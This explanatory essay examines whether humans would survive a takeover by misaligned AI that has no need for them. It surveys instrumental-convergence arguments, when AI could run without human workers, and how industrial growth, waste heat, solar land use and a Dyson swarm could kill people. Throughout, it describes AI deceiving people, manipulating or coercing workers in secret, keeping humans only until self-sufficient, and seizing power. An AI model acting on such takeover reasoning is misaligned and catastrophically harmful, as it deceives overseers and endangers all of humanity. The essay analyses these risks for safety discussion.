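# Would humans survive a misaligned AI that had no need for them?

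## What the claim says and what would count as survival

A misaligned AI has goals that differ from what its developers intended, in ways that affect how it uses power. In a hypothetical AI takeover, such systems gain effectively all power over what happens on Earth, without human consent. Writers on AI risk have long disagreed about what would happen to people afterwards. Some expect everyone to die, and a common short explanation is that the AI would have no need for humans. Others expect at least some people to survive even if a takeover happens.

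The short explanation packs several steps into one. Written out, they are roughly these:

1. One or more misaligned AIs hold effectively all power.
2. Their goals place no value on whether humans live.
3. They do not need humans for labour, knowledge or anything else.
4. Their goals go better with more resources, including resources that humans use or consist of. Or humans pose a threat, and removing it helps.
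5. Therefore humans die.

If an AI does not need humans, it has one less reason to keep them alive, but this does not give it a reason to kill them. People don't need the limpets on most coastlines, and the limpets survive because nobody wants the rocks badly enough to clear them. Building a harbour there would kill them. To conclude that humans would die, one must also assume that the AI gains something from our absence and that nothing else gives it a reason to spare us. The numbered version of the argument leaves the second premise unstated, and most of the serious disagreement is about it.

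Katja Grace argues in AI Impacts' *We don't trade with ants* that a powerless creature can still be useful. Ants, for example, could do a good deal for people if the two could communicate. She is responding to some people's reasoning that if AI outpowers us as we outpower ants, we must be useless to it and will almost certainly be exterminated. Even if she is wrong about usefulness, it would take a separate argument to show that an AI would exterminate us because we were useless to it.

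### Where a motive to kill would come from

The claim usually rests on instrumental reasoning, which means choosing an action because it helps achieve a further goal. Having a goal in this sense doesn't require feelings. In Cold Takes' *Why Would AI "Aim" To Defeat Humanity?*, Holden Karnofsky gives the example of the chess computer Deep Blue, which calculated which moves led towards checkmate and played them, without desiring checkmate the way a person desires food. He then imagines an AI assistant with a web browser and a bank card, whose user asks for a great TV at a great price. Deceiving a seller or exploiting a security hole could help the assistant fulfil that request, and it would need no malice to do either.

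Karnofsky also explains how a system could end up with aims that nobody chose. Suppose a human judge rates an AI's answers during training and is sometimes wrong. In those cases, a system that gives whatever answer the judge will believe scores higher than one that answers honestly. Over many rounds, training therefore pushes the system towards saying what the judge will believe, although everyone involved wanted it to be honest.

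The claim that almost any goal leads an AI to seek resources goes back to the computer scientist Steve Omohundro. *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) argued that even a chess-playing robot would try to acquire resources "without regard for anyone else’s safety" unless its designers took great care. *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a conference talk on the paper, lists these resources in very general terms: space, time, free energy and matter.

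The philosopher Nick Bostrom turned this into two theses in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). The orthogonality thesis is that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. The instrumental convergence thesis is that many intelligent agents will probably pursue certain intermediate goals, such as staying in existence and acquiring resources, because these help with so many final goals. His example is an AI that values only the decimals of pi. It might cooperate with people for years if cooperation produced the most decimals, but it would destroy humanity once it expected that to produce more. Bostrom explains in a footnote why humans would affect its plans: "Human beings might constitute potential threats; they certainly constitute physical resources."

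Eliezer Yudkowsky, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), wrote the best-known version of the claim. In a chapter of *Global Catastrophic Risks*, Yudkowsky (2008) wrote that the AI neither hates you nor loves you, but you are made of "atoms which it can use for something else". He later put the idea in economic terms, saying that leaving you alive is an opportunity cost. Caplan (2016) quotes this from a list of Yudkowsky's premises, which Caplan, an economist, answered point by point. The economic wording is less vivid but more exact, since it doesn't require human bodies to be an especially good source of atoms. If an agent places no value on our survival and has no other reason to want it, any net gain from killing us is reason enough to do it.

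The resource premise has exceptions. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, points out that a goal might be easy to satisfy or concern only the near future. She also doubts that useful AI systems must be maximisers. A system could behave like someone trying to make Walmart profitable, who plans, forecasts and watches competitors but never looks for ways to control everything that affects Walmart's profits.

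Bostrom argues that even an AI with an easily satisfied goal could use unlimited resources. If it wanted exactly 32 paperclips, it could keep checking that it really had 32. But that applies to an agent that maximizes expected value, and Grace doubts that AIs will do this. Her exceptions are weaker here, though, because the question is about AIs that have already taken over the world, and a system content to run a supermarket chain is unlikely to have done that.

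Ryan Greenblatt writes in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025) that if several AIs share power and only some of them want rapid industrial growth, the growth happens anyway unless the others make a deal with them or fight them.

### Why people expect some humans to persist

Many people nevertheless have the intuition that some humans would survive a takeover, whatever the AI wants. They often mean quite different things by this, and each version is an objection to a different part of the argument.

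One version of the claim is that humans are hard to kill. Several readers argued this in reply to *But why would the AI kill us?* (2023), in which the MIRI researcher Nate Soares set out the case for extinction. One thought that the first AI to attempt extermination might well be unable to carry it out. Another doubted that machines efficient enough to take people apart for their atoms are physically possible. These objections concern an AI's ability to kill us, not its motive, and they are strongest before or during a takeover. Once AIs have effectively all power, this version depends on the chance that scattered groups would escape notice or not be worth hunting down.

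Another version is that space contains so much energy and matter that the AI could mine asteroids and leave Earth alone. Soares replies that an indifferent AI can take both the asteroids and the biosphere, as long as the biosphere contains more energy than it takes to extract. It might also block the sunlight that people depend on, without touching anybody. Soares's reply seems right for a truly indifferent AI, because the ease of sparing people is a reason to spare them only if the AI wants them to survive at least a little.

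But the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, in a comment under the post, centred his objection on how few resources an AI would give up by sparing humans. He argued that even a tiny preference about them, in either direction, would therefore outweigh the incidental gains from taking their resources. So the size of the universe would not save humans by itself, but it reduces how much an AI would have to care about them to spare them.

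The LessWrong post *Wanted the AIs will need humans arguments* collects claims that AI will always need something humans have, and will therefore preserve them. The post distinguishes these from trade arguments, which hold that the AI would gain more by dealing with people than by destroying them. The claims it collects hold that the AI would lose something irreplaceable if it destroyed people. One reader reported two reasons from an interview with the novelist Vernor Vinge: removing every dependency from a complicated system is very hard, and humans would serve as a backup, since they would build up to advanced machines again if all the existing ones disappeared.

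An essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, *What would power seeking misaligned AGI actually do*, compares people to bees. Bees that understood pollination could have foreseen that humans would have an incentive to look after them. Yudkowsky and Soares reject hopes of this kind in *Its Favorite Things*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, because humans are almost never the most efficient solution to a problem. That objection applies to the bee comparison, which holds only until something pollinates better. A reader of the LessWrong post also remarked that an AI's need for humans does not amount to a good outcome for them.

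Humans might also be useful to an AI as something to study. One contributor to the same discussion expected a broad range of superintelligences to study their own origins closely, because that would help them understand aliens they might meet later. An AI could have this reason without sharing any human values, but it is less clear that this would protect anyone. Another contributor suggested that an AI could store much of humanity, "or at least detailed scans and blueprints", with few resources. An AI that wanted the information might keep only the scans.

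The last version of the claim is that something will care about us. Soares gives the example of horses, whose population collapsed after the car arrived and which remain largely because some people like having them around. He accepts that an AI would not kill humans if it liked having them around more than anything it could make out of them. But he doubts that anyone knows how to build such an AI, and he thinks getting an AI to care even slightly is almost as hard as the whole alignment problem. Greenblatt thinks slight caring is much more likely than Soares does. He also points out that the caring need not come from the AI, since some other party with power might want humans alive and compensate the AI for keeping them alive.

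### Extinction, mass death and disempowerment

People who argue about survival often mean different things by it. Extinction is the death of every human. Killing 99 per cent of the world's population would be the worst event in history, but it would not be extinction, because about 80 million people would remain. Disempowerment means that humans stay alive but permanently lose control over their future. It could come with billions of deaths or with none. A takeover by definition takes control away from humans, so any survivors would still be disempowered, at least for as long as the AIs kept their power.

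Even people who follow the subject often confuse these outcomes. One reader of Soares's post had assumed that nearly everyone in the field expected literal extinction from misaligned AI. After seeing the comments, the reader no longer knew whether "P(doom)", the field's slang for the probability of disaster, meant the chance of misaligned AI, of everyone dying, or of something generally bad. Another commenter thought the ambiguity was harmful because most people care much more about whether they and their families will die than about who controls distant galaxies. A warning of certain death would therefore mislead them if the speaker meant the loss of the galaxies. Soares agreed that nobody should say "humanity will die" to mean that humanity will be confined to the solar system, though he thought that outcome unlikely.

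In some cases, it is also unclear whether anyone has survived. The main one is the upload, a running digital copy of a person's brain. Greenblatt counts an upload as survival if the person consents to it or would be fine with it on reflection, and as death otherwise. He also counts rewiring someone's brain as death if the AI changes it so thoroughly that a very different person results, such as one who wholeheartedly approves of the AI. He calls the outcome extinction only if the takeover causes every human to die within 300 years.

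Soares defines survival differently. If an AI replaced people with an optimised facsimile of humanity, he would not say that it had spared them. He allows that aliens might one day restore people from stored brain states, but he would still call the destruction of everyone's bodies death. A future in which all human bodies are gone but people who had chosen to be uploaded live on could therefore be survival by Greenblatt's definition and death by Soares's, even if the two agreed on the facts.

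### What both sides accept

Once the terms are defined, the two camps agree on more than their headlines suggest. Soares limits his 2023 post to an AI that is indifferent to humanity, meaning that it places no value, positive or negative, on whether humans live. When critics pressed him, he acknowledged that the whole argument also needs the premise that AI is unlikely to care about us at all. He believes that premise, but he did not set out to defend it in the post.

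Greenblatt finds it implausible that a takeover would make universal death overwhelmingly likely, and he puts the chance of extinction far lower. Yet he starts from nearly the same conditional, that if AIs had effectively all power, did not care about keeping humans alive and had no outside incentive to do so, all humans would die, probably as a by-product of industrial expansion.

The two conditionals differ only in that Soares's requires the AI to be indifferent to humans, while Greenblatt's also requires that nobody else give it a reason to spare them. A commenter under Soares's post argued that an indifferent AI might still keep humans for trade, for science, or because it was unsure how other powerful beings would respond to their destruction. Soares found the more exotic of these possibilities relatively implausible but did not claim high confidence against them.

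So the remaining dispute is over whether the conditions would hold in a real takeover. Humans would not necessarily be safe if the conditions failed, though. Greenblatt describes two other ways for people to die, neither of which requires indifference. AIs might kill large numbers of people to make a takeover more likely to succeed, or they might actively want people dead or changed beyond recognition. A very small preference for keeping humans alive could be enough to protect them from the side effects of industry, but he does not expect it to do much against either of these other dangers.

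## When an AI could do without human workers

The premise that AIs have no need for humans is false today. People make the chips that AI systems run on, maintain the buildings that house them, and operate the power stations that supply their electricity. If everyone died tomorrow, the AIs would stop working soon afterwards. The premise therefore assumes that machines will one day do all of this work. Until they do, an AI that acts to keep itself running has a strong reason not to kill everybody.

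### What a data centre depends on

Few people work inside a data centre. AI data centres typically employ between 15 and 300 people, according to a Data Centre Geeks analysis cited in Information Age's *Meta’s robots threaten data centre jobs*. Meta's US$50 billion (approximate) Hyperion site in Louisiana should create 7,500 jobs during construction but only 1,000 permanent ones.

But the on-site staff are only the end of a long supply chain, which Ajeya Cotra of the AI evaluation organisation METR describes in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence. To add hardware, people have to mine very pure quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch the wafers into chips with lithography machines, and construct buildings to house the chips and power stations to run them. The buildings also need cooling, water and cabling. Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chip designer Nvidia, expects building factories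 and data centres to take hundreds of thousands of workers, according to Infobae's *Meta estaría probando robots para reparar servidores y conectar cables* (2026).

Cotra debated the whole chain with Timothy B. Lee, of the newsletter Understanding AI, in *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*. She guesses that it takes tens of millions of people to sustain the current AI population, though she says she doesn't know the number and would like somebody to work it out. Lee emphasises how widely the work is spread. If robots can do 99 per cent of the work at a mine in Chile, someone still has to be there to do the rest, and the same goes for climbing telephone poles and threading fibre through crawl spaces.

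Machines do some of this work in late 2026. TechRadar's *Meta is testing robot arms inside data centers* reports that Meta has spent about a year testing two-armed robots at its Iowa campus, where they handle network cables under human supervision. A much simpler device, a mechanical finger, presses a power button when a person elsewhere gives the order. In Ohio, Meta is testing a wheeled machine with a robotic arm on jobs such as reseating components. Workers complain that the autonomous robots spend far too long charging. According to Infobae, one employee estimated that automation could replace up to 80 per cent of some people's workload. That is one person's guess, and robots can work much more easily in a data centre, with its flat floors and rows of similar racks, than in a mine.

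Lee supposes that chip factories are already heavily automated. He thinks people remain there mainly because machines break and someone must know how to fix them, but he admits that he doesn't know the industry well enough to hold a strong view.

### Three thresholds

How much of the chain an AI must take over depends on how long it needs to last without us. It helps to separate three thresholds:

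- *Running unattended*: the AI keeps working for some weeks although nobody touches the hardware. Power and cooling have to hold out, and there has to be enough spare capacity to cover the chips that fail.
- *Upkeep*: robots repair and replace broken parts, in the power stations and the grid as well as in the data centre, from stocks that already exist.
- *Full production*: machines make new chips, robots and power stations from raw materials, with no human help at any step.

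Cotra's definition of self-sufficiency in Planned Obsolescence requires full production, meaning that the AIs could keep making more copies of themselves indefinitely if every human suddenly died. An AI capable only of upkeep could outlive us, but it would shut down once it ran out of some part it couldn't make. More efficient software would let it run more copies on the same hardware, but Cotra expects those gains to run out.

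A site with its own power supply and plenty of spare parts looks fairly close to being able to run unattended for a few weeks. Upkeep is much harder, mostly because of the grid. Cotra points out that if people died while they were still running the power stations, even a very capable AI might struggle to build robots quickly enough to keep the electricity on.

The published forecasts are for when AI could handle all production without human workers. In January 2026 Cotra wrote that a self-sufficient AI population might exist within five years and was more likely than not within ten. Lee puts the chance below 10 per cent within 20 years. His median is 50 years, and he gives a 10 or 20 per cent chance that it never happens. He accepts that an AI could reach a weaker milestone a decade or more earlier, making all the decisions and directing human workers through cameras and earpieces. It would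 still depend on people's physical work, but no longer on their expertise.

Cotra and Lee disagree mostly about robots. Cotra thinks today's humanoid robots need better control software more than better bodies. Binder (2026) agrees in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, noting that human operators have handled radioactive material through remote manipulators since the late 1940s, and that amputees have farmed and welded with split-hook prostheses that have no sense of touch. If a person can do skilled work with such crude equipment, a sufficiently capable AI should be able to as well.

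That is a good answer to worries about robot hands, but it doesn't address Lee's other worry, durability. A human body can work for decades and heals when cut, while a robot whose elbow motor wears out after a week has to go back to the factory. A forecast Lee got wrong also supports his doubts. Six years before the debate, he thought small delivery robots would soon be everywhere because they already worked, but they still aren't.

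They also disagree about tacit knowledge, meaning know-how that nobody has written down. Lee thinks that if every employee in the semiconductor industry disappeared but the machines and textbooks remained, the rest of humanity might take decades to restart the factories. Cotra replies that companies will train AIs on this know-how because it is profitable, and that more capable AIs could work out the rest by trial and error. She expects the incentive to train them to be strong, since AI companies already want more chips than TSMC, the Taiwanese manufacturer, can supply.

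*Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) describes a far slower path to full automation. Moravec's paradox is the observation that movement and perception, which come easily to people, are harder to automate than abstract reasoning. In the paper's numerical example, cognitive work becomes fully automatable after about 11.5 years and physical work after about 92. The 80-year gap follows from assuming that an hour of physical labour takes about ten million times as much computation as an hour of cognitive labour, and that the available computation grows by about 20 per cent a year. If computation doubled every year instead, the gap would shrink to about 23 years, so the example should not be used to predict a date.

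### How fast robots could multiply

Even if robots were good enough to replace human workers, an AI would need a great many of them. In *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, Denain and Rivière (2026) estimate that manufacturers built about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025 and that output was doubling every six months. They warn that the trend starts from a tiny base and that most buyers wanted the robots for research or marketing.

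They then suppose that robots become able to do most manual work, so that demand jumps at the end of 2027. They think the world could clearly be making 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030, and that 5 to 10 million is plausible. The tightest constraint is the supply of high-precision reducers, the gears between a motor and a joint. Current output would be enough for roughly 500,000 humanoids a year. New factories also take at least six to nine months to build in China and usually two years or more in the West.

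At 10 million robots a year, building one for each of the tens of millions of people in Cotra's guess would take several years, or less if each robot worked around the clock. Reaching that rate would take about 40,000 construction workers and between 40,000 and 120,000 factory staff. So an AI that wanted to replace its human workers would at first need more of them in these jobs.

Denain and Rivière assume that human engineers and managers run the expansion, and they mostly leave out robots that build robots. Binder uses US government tables of what each of 402 industries buys from the others to estimate how fast the economy could grow if robots replaced all human labour and the economy reinvested what it made. With 2017 production methods, output would double about once a year. Growth would be slower at first, because today's economy has few robots and few of the machine tools needed to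 make them. Binder expects the first doubling of overall output to take several years, and the first doubling of electricity generation to take about four.

Others think it could go faster. Binder himself calculates that a $30,000 robot working day and night at a job that pays $30 an hour would pay for itself in six weeks. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues from similar returns that the robot population could double within months. It also notes that duckweed doubles its biomass in under 48 hours, which at least shows that physics permits very fast copying. A reader of the LessWrong post *The industrial explosion* objected that its minimum doubling time might be too low, because a solar-powered factory needs a certain amount of energy to copy itself.

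Robots that wear out quickly might never get this process started. Zaccone, Tunstall and Ausubel (2026), in *When will androids outnumber humans?*, give the condition as a formula:

P = (r / δ) × exp(K × a)

Here r is the number of new robots that each existing robot helps to produce per year, δ is the fraction of robots that wear out per year, and a is the size of the robot population relative to a billion. K measures how much each robot's productivity changes as the population grows. Robot-made production sustains its own growth only if P is greater than 1. If we ignore the last factor, this means each robot must account for more than one new robot in an average robot lifetime. That is more than one every five years if robots last five years, but more than one a week if they last a week, which is Lee's point about repair in another form. Zaccone and colleagues have no data on r, since robots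 don't yet reproduce in this way, and they present their dates as scenarios.

An AI could also control an enormous and rapidly growing industry while still depending on people for the last few per cent of the work. Binder argues that if humans still had to do one task in 20, production could grow 20-fold before it ran short of workers, because people freed from the other 19 tasks could do the remaining one. That seems right about growth, but the same economy would stop if the humans died.

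### What dependence buys

While an AI needs workers, it has a reason to keep them alive and cooperative, even if it doesn't value their lives. Cotra notes in Planned Obsolescence that AIs would have to be self-sufficient before they killed everyone, or they would destroy themselves too. This reasoning assumes that the AIs want to keep running and judge their own abilities correctly.

AIs' need for human workers may not prevent a takeover, since Cotra thinks it plausible that AIs could keep firm control of the world while still relying on humans for key physical tasks. It also wouldn't protect everyone. If her guess is right that tens of millions of people could keep today's AIs running, they would need at most about one per cent of humanity, and about 99 per cent could die without stopping them. However, it is hard to see how the essential workers could keep working through billions of deaths,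 so an AI that depended on them would probably have to avoid mass killing.

An AI might also have a political reason to kill fewer people. In notes for Redwood Research, Greenblatt finds it plausible that doing so would help the AI keep human allies for some transitional period. This could protect people who do no maintenance work, because an ally might be useful as an official or a soldier. But this protection, too, would last only as long as the transition.

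An AI that plans ahead can work towards no longer needing people, much as Bostrom's pi-calculating AI cooperates with them until cooperation stops serving its goal. Cotra suggests that AIs could get there partly by manipulating or coercing people into building the infrastructure, perhaps in secret. They might not have to do much, because she expects AI companies and chip manufacturers to race to automate their own operations anyway, as the cheaper and faster option.

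Workers would also lose bargaining power well before the AI stopped needing them. Tens of millions of people spread over every continent are difficult to coerce. Cotra observes in the debate with Lee that once the AI needs only thousands or hundreds of workers, a small group of coerced people or willing defectors could be enough.

An AI could stop needing human workers before they stopped being useful to it. In a later post in Planned Obsolescence, Cotra divides the automation of any industry into stages. At "adequacy", machines can barely keep producing without people. At "parity", removing the AIs would slow progress more than removing the people. At "supremacy", output would rise if the people left, because their work would no longer justify the food and effort needed to keep them. Between adequacy and supremacy in AI production, an AI could survive without humans but would lose output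 by killing them. That period may be short. Cotra expects AI research to go from adequacy to supremacy in about three years, and she thinks reaching the same stages in production would then mainly require building and installing enough machines. Comparative advantage, the principle that trade can benefit both sides even when one is worse at everything, might keep humans useful for longer.

### Humans as permanent caretakers

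Vinge's idea that humans would serve as a backup is meant to apply even after AIs become self-sufficient. It has some merit, because a good backup fails for different reasons from the system it protects, and people differ from computers in most of the relevant ways. Cotra lists geomagnetic storms among the dangers an AI civilisation might have to guard against. A storm that wrecked the grid would leave human bodies unharmed, and so would a software fault that disabled every copy of an AI at once. People could then improvise repairs.

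The obvious reply is that purpose-built machines would do this better. An AI could store spare hardware in sealed, shielded sites far apart, with a different design at each so that one fault couldn't disable them all. These machines wouldn't need farms, and they wouldn't try to take the world back while the AI was down. Human caretakers would probably also be slow. Lee's story about the vanished semiconductor workers was meant to show that AIs would lack know-how, but it applies at least as well to people who have not run a chip factory for generations. The AI would have to keep training them, and keep them obedient without destroying the independence of mind that made them useful in an emergency.

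The caretaker argument is stronger early on. Cotra expects a period in which robots do most of the work and nobody is sure how replaceable the remaining humans are. The AI might be unsure too, and since killing everyone is irreversible, it would be sensible to keep some people in case it needed them. But it could find out by running part of its industry without people for some years and seeing what broke. It might also need only a few thousand caretakers, so its need for people would not protect most of them, even during this period.

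People could instead try to make the AI permanently dependent on them, for example by keeping control of some physical system that it cannot run without. This would work as long as the AI could not build a substitute, but it would also give the AI a reason to build one.

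## How humans could die as a side effect of industrial growth

An economy run entirely by machines could keep running in conditions that would kill people. Its factories would need electricity, raw materials and cooling, but not harvests, drinkable rivers or summers mild enough to work outdoors. People keep industry from ruining these things partly because they have to live with the results, whether as owners, workers or voters. AIs that had taken over and were indifferent to humans would have a reason to avoid pollution only where it damaged machines.

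In his notes for Redwood Research, Greenblatt lists ways in which industrial expansion could kill people without anyone intending to. The AIs might boil the oceans, use up the biosphere for energy and material, or take the whole Earth apart. He doesn't estimate how much growth each would require, but basic physics gives rough answers, which suggest that people would be dying long before the oceans boiled.

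### Waste heat

Almost all the energy that machines use ends up as heat. Earth can lose that heat only by radiating it into space, and it has to become warmer to radiate more.

Sunlight is a useful benchmark for how much heat would matter. Earth intercepts about 1.7 × 10^17 watts from the Sun and reflects about 30 per cent of it, so it absorbs about 1.2 × 10^17 watts. Humans now use about 2 × 10^13 watts, or one part in 6,000 of that absorbed power.

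Balbi and Lingam (2024), in *Waste Heat and Habitability*, calculate how much a planet warms when a technological species adds heat of its own. The radiation from a surface rises with the fourth power of its absolute temperature. If waste heat equals a fraction f of the sunlight that the planet absorbs, their formula for the warming comes to:

ΔT = T₀ × [(1 + f)^(1/4) − 1]

T₀ is the average surface temperature without the extra heat, about 288 kelvin (15 °C) for Earth. If waste heat reached 15 per cent of absorbed sunlight, or 1.8 × 10^16 watts, the surface would warm by roughly 10 °C, because the fourth root of 1.15 is about 1.036. Producing that much heat would take about 900 times present energy use, or just under ten doublings.

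The formula ignores feedbacks, such as warmer air holding more water vapour, which traps more heat. Balbi and Lingam compare it with climate simulations of the waste heat that industrial regions such as western Europe might produce in 2100. The formula predicts 0.36 °C of warming, while the simulations gave 0.44 to 0.54 °C. The comparison covers only a very small warming, but it suggests that 10 °C is more likely to be too low than too high.

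Waste heat contributes little to global warming today. It averages 0.04 watts per square metre of Earth's surface, compared with 2.7 for human-emitted greenhouse gases. At human rates of growth, it would take centuries to become dangerous. Balbi and Lingam cite an earlier estimate of about 10 °C of warming after 350 years of present energy trends, and find that growth in energy use of around 1 per cent a year could make an Earth-like planet uninhabitable within about 1,000 years.

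An automated economy could get there much sooner. Binder expects electricity generation to double in four years, then double again in two. If each of the remaining eight doublings took a year, which is his long-run pace for the whole economy, all ten would take 14 years. In *The AI industrial explosion part 3 going faster*, his central estimate of the maximum rate is one doubling every four to eight months. At that rate, the last eight doublings would take about three to five years. These calculations assume that energy use grows at the same rate as output.

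It is much less certain that anyone would build an economy like this. Moorhouse (2026) is a podcast interview with Binder, and the person who reposted it on the Effective Altruism Forum thought Binder's analyses showed that an industrial explosion was possible but "say very little about its likelihood". That seems fair, because Binder's fastest growth rates require the owners of the machines to reinvest nearly everything they produce, and misaligned AIs might or might not want to.

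Ten degrees of warming would be nearly twice the warming since the last ice age. It would wreck much of the world's farming, and in hot, humid regions a healthy person could die from spending the day outside. It probably wouldn't kill everyone, since people could still live in the far north and south. But exponential growth leaves little time between a climate that kills billions and one that kills everyone. Two more doublings would raise the warming to about 36 °C, and a third would raise it to about 63 °C.

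Heat would affect the AI's machines much less than it would affect humans. A power station that runs on heat can turn at most a fraction 1 − T_C/T_H of that heat into useful work, where T_H is the absolute temperature of the hot side and T_C that of the surroundings. With a hot side of 900 kelvin, warming the surroundings from 300 to 340 kelvin lowers this limit only from 67 to 62 per cent. Chips already run at temperatures that would scald a person. An AI would lose some efficiency if it let Earth become too hot for humans to survive, but its industry could keep growing for several doublings after they had died.

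### Fossil fuels, farmland and food

Carbon dioxide could become a problem well before waste heat did. Binder expects cheap oil to run out once the economy has grown severalfold, but he thinks coal and natural gas could power growth for much longer, and that their effect on the climate would limit their use before supply did. He also calculates that an economy that didn't burn them would grow more slowly, with a doubling time closer to two years than one at today's production costs. People might accept slower growth to protect the climate, but an AI that wanted to grow quickly and didn't care about the climate would have a reason to burn the coal.

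If energy use grew 30-fold with the same mix of fuels, each year would release as much carbon dioxide as three decades do now. That growth takes only about five doublings. By then, waste heat would have warmed the planet by less than half a degree.

The AI might prefer solar power, especially if panels kept getting cheaper. Solar power causes much less direct warming, because most of the light that falls on a panel would have heated the ground anyway. Balbi and Lingam point out that panels still add heat by absorbing light that Earth would otherwise have reflected. At most, if perfectly black panels covered the entire planet, the share of sunlight absorbed would rise from 70 to 100 per cent, which by their formula means about 27 °C of warming.

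Long before that, solar power would compete with people for land. Good panels in sunny places might average 40 watts per square metre over day and night. At that rate, supplying 30 times present energy use would require about 15 million square kilometres of panels, roughly the area of all the world's cropland, and 300 times would require all the land on Earth. An AI would probably start with deserts, which are sunny and easy to build on, but once it ran out of desert it would have no reason to spare farmland.

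People could also starve without losing any land. By common estimates, about half the world's population depends on food grown with synthetic fertiliser. Farms also need diesel, pumps and spare parts, and cities need ships and lorries to bring the food in. If AIs that controlled industry diverted the gas, steel and electricity behind these supplies to other uses, billions of people would go hungry within a year or two. This could happen without any industrial growth. It would be less likely to cause extinction, because some subsistence farmers and foragers could survive without these supplies until they lost their land or the climate became unlivable.

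### The biosphere as fuel

In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares suggests that an AI could kill humans more directly, by burning living things for energy to do whatever it was going to do a little faster. The extra speed might let its probes reach galaxies that the expansion of the universe would otherwise carry out of range. He recalls that burning a square metre of biosphere yields about ten times as much energy as sunlight delivers to the same area in a day, but warns that he hasn't checked the figure in years.

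Living things contain roughly 550 billion tonnes of carbon, mostly in plants. Burning them all would release about 2 × 10^22 joules, which is about as much energy as Earth's land receives from sunlight in eight days. Per square metre, an average forest would yield more than this land-wide average, and the open ocean would yield hardly anything.

The biosphere would not provide much fuel for an industrial AI. Burning all of it would supply present human energy use for about 30 years, but for only 13 days at the level of energy use that warms Earth by 10 °C. Solar panels on cleared land would take less than six weeks to collect as much energy as the vegetation had contained, so for an AI that needed energy, the land under a forest would be worth much more than the forest. Human bodies would provide even less energy, since they hold only about one ten-thousandth of the carbon in living things.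 People would starve because the AI had burned or cleared everything they eat.

Even so, Soares is right that an indifferent AI could harvest energy from the biosphere as well as the Sun. But his condition, that the biosphere must yield more energy than it takes to collect, is slightly too weak. Robots sent to cut down forests can't build solar panels at the same time, so the AI must also gain more from the forests than it would by using those robots elsewhere. It would often meet this stricter condition, because it would be clearing the land to build on anyway and could also burn the wood.

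### Losing the Sun

A Dyson swarm is a very large set of collectors orbiting the Sun. A complete one would capture most of the Sun's light. Earth would freeze unless the builders left a gap for light to reach it, and an indifferent AI would have no reason to leave one.

Armstrong and Sandberg (2013), in *Eternity in six hours*, describe how a civilisation could build such a swarm by taking the planet Mercury apart. They wanted to know how hard it would be for anyone, human or alien, to colonise distant galaxies, and they were not writing about threats to humanity. Their design rests on five assumptions:

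- The collectors deliver a third of the solar energy they receive back to Mercury in usable form.
- The work starts with one square kilometre of solar panels on Mercury's surface.
- A tenth of the available energy goes into launching material into space, at a cost of about nine megajoules per kilogram. The rest goes into breaking up and processing rock, or is lost.
- Turning the material into collectors and moving them into position takes five years.
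- Half of Mercury's material is suitable for collectors.

The collectors power further mining, which provides the material for more collectors. By a rough calculation, the original square kilometre of panels could launch enough material in five years for almost 700 square kilometres of new collectors, each of which could then do the same. The first collectors arrive only after five years, so the available power rises in steps at first, then gradually settles into smooth exponential growth. Mercury is gone after 31 years and 85 days, and it loses most of its mass in the last four years.

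Earth would darken later still, because material takes five years to become a working collector. For the first three decades, people on Earth would notice almost no change in the Sun. Most of the swarm would reach its final orbits between roughly year 32 and year 36. By then it would be nearly tripling each year, so it would go from blocking a tenth of the sunlight to blocking almost all of it in a little over two years. By the same formula used for waste heat, a 10 per cent loss of sunlight would eventually cool the surface by about 7 °C, and a 50 per cent loss by about 46 °C, although the oceans would slow the cooling. Harvests would fail before the seas froze, since crops need light as well as warmth.

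The 31-year schedule is probably too fast for the design as described. The blog post *Disassembling Mercury at High Temperature* points out that launching the planet's material also heats what remains. Mercury can lose heat only by radiation, so the launch machinery would melt about two decades into the project. If Mercury's surface has to stay below 2,000 kelvin, around the melting point of rock and iron, the post's method implies that dismantling the whole planet would take roughly 850 years. With a limit of 4,000 kelvin, the melting point of the most heat-resistant material known, it would take about 50 years.

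But the builders may not need the whole planet. The design allows enough mass for iron collectors half a millimetre thick, but Armstrong and Sandberg expect a far thinner film on a framework of struts would do. If the swarm needed only a hundredth of Mercury's mass, launching it at 2,000 kelvin would take about 14 years. The blog post also suggests mining asteroids, which have weaker gravity and can shed heat more easily because they are spread out. So the objection counts strongly against this timetable, but only weakly against the idea that an AI could dim the Sun within a human lifetime.

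An AI may not need a complete swarm. The "six hours" in the paper's title is how long a finished swarm would take to collect enough energy to send probes to every galaxy within their reach. A swarm that covered 1 per cent of the sky around the Sun could collect that much in about 25 days, and would cool Earth by less than a degree. An AI that only wanted to send the probes could stop there, but one that wanted as much energy as possible near the Sun would keep building.

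### Which effect would come first

Christiano replied to Soares that industry wrecking Earth's climate was much more important than the Dyson swarm, and easier to believe. The figures above support him. The table shows what happens as industry on Earth grows. The warming column assumes the energy comes from sources other than sunlight falling on Earth, such as nuclear power, while the land column assumes all the energy comes from solar panels.

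| Energy use compared with today | Doublings | Warming from waste heat, before feedbacks | Land needed for solar panels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 times | about 5 | 0.4 °C | as much as all cropland |
| 300 times | just over 8 | 3.5 °C | all land |
| 900 times | just under 10 | 10 °C | three times all land |
| 3,600 times | just under 12 | 36 °C | more than Earth's whole surface |
| 11,000 times | 13 to 14 | 85 °C, for an average of about 100 °C | more than Earth's whole surface |

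Food shortages could therefore come first, followed by greenhouse warming if the AI burned coal and gas, or by the loss of farmland if it used solar power. Waste heat would become deadly after output doubled a few more times. If output doubled every year or two, all this could happen within 10 to 25 years. A swarm built on Armstrong and Sandberg's schedule would barely have begun to dim the Sun by then, even if the AI had started work on Mercury on the first day.

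An AI might move its industry into space before Earth became so hot. It would eventually have good reason to, because it could keep adding surfaces there to radiate heat, while Earth's surface area is fixed. The Mercury project starts with one square kilometre of panels, so it wouldn't require a vast economy on Earth. A patient AI could leave Earth mostly alone for three decades while the swarm grew. But Soares's point about the biosphere applies here too, since an AI in a hurry could build on Earth and in space at the same time.

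### An AI that does not want to grow

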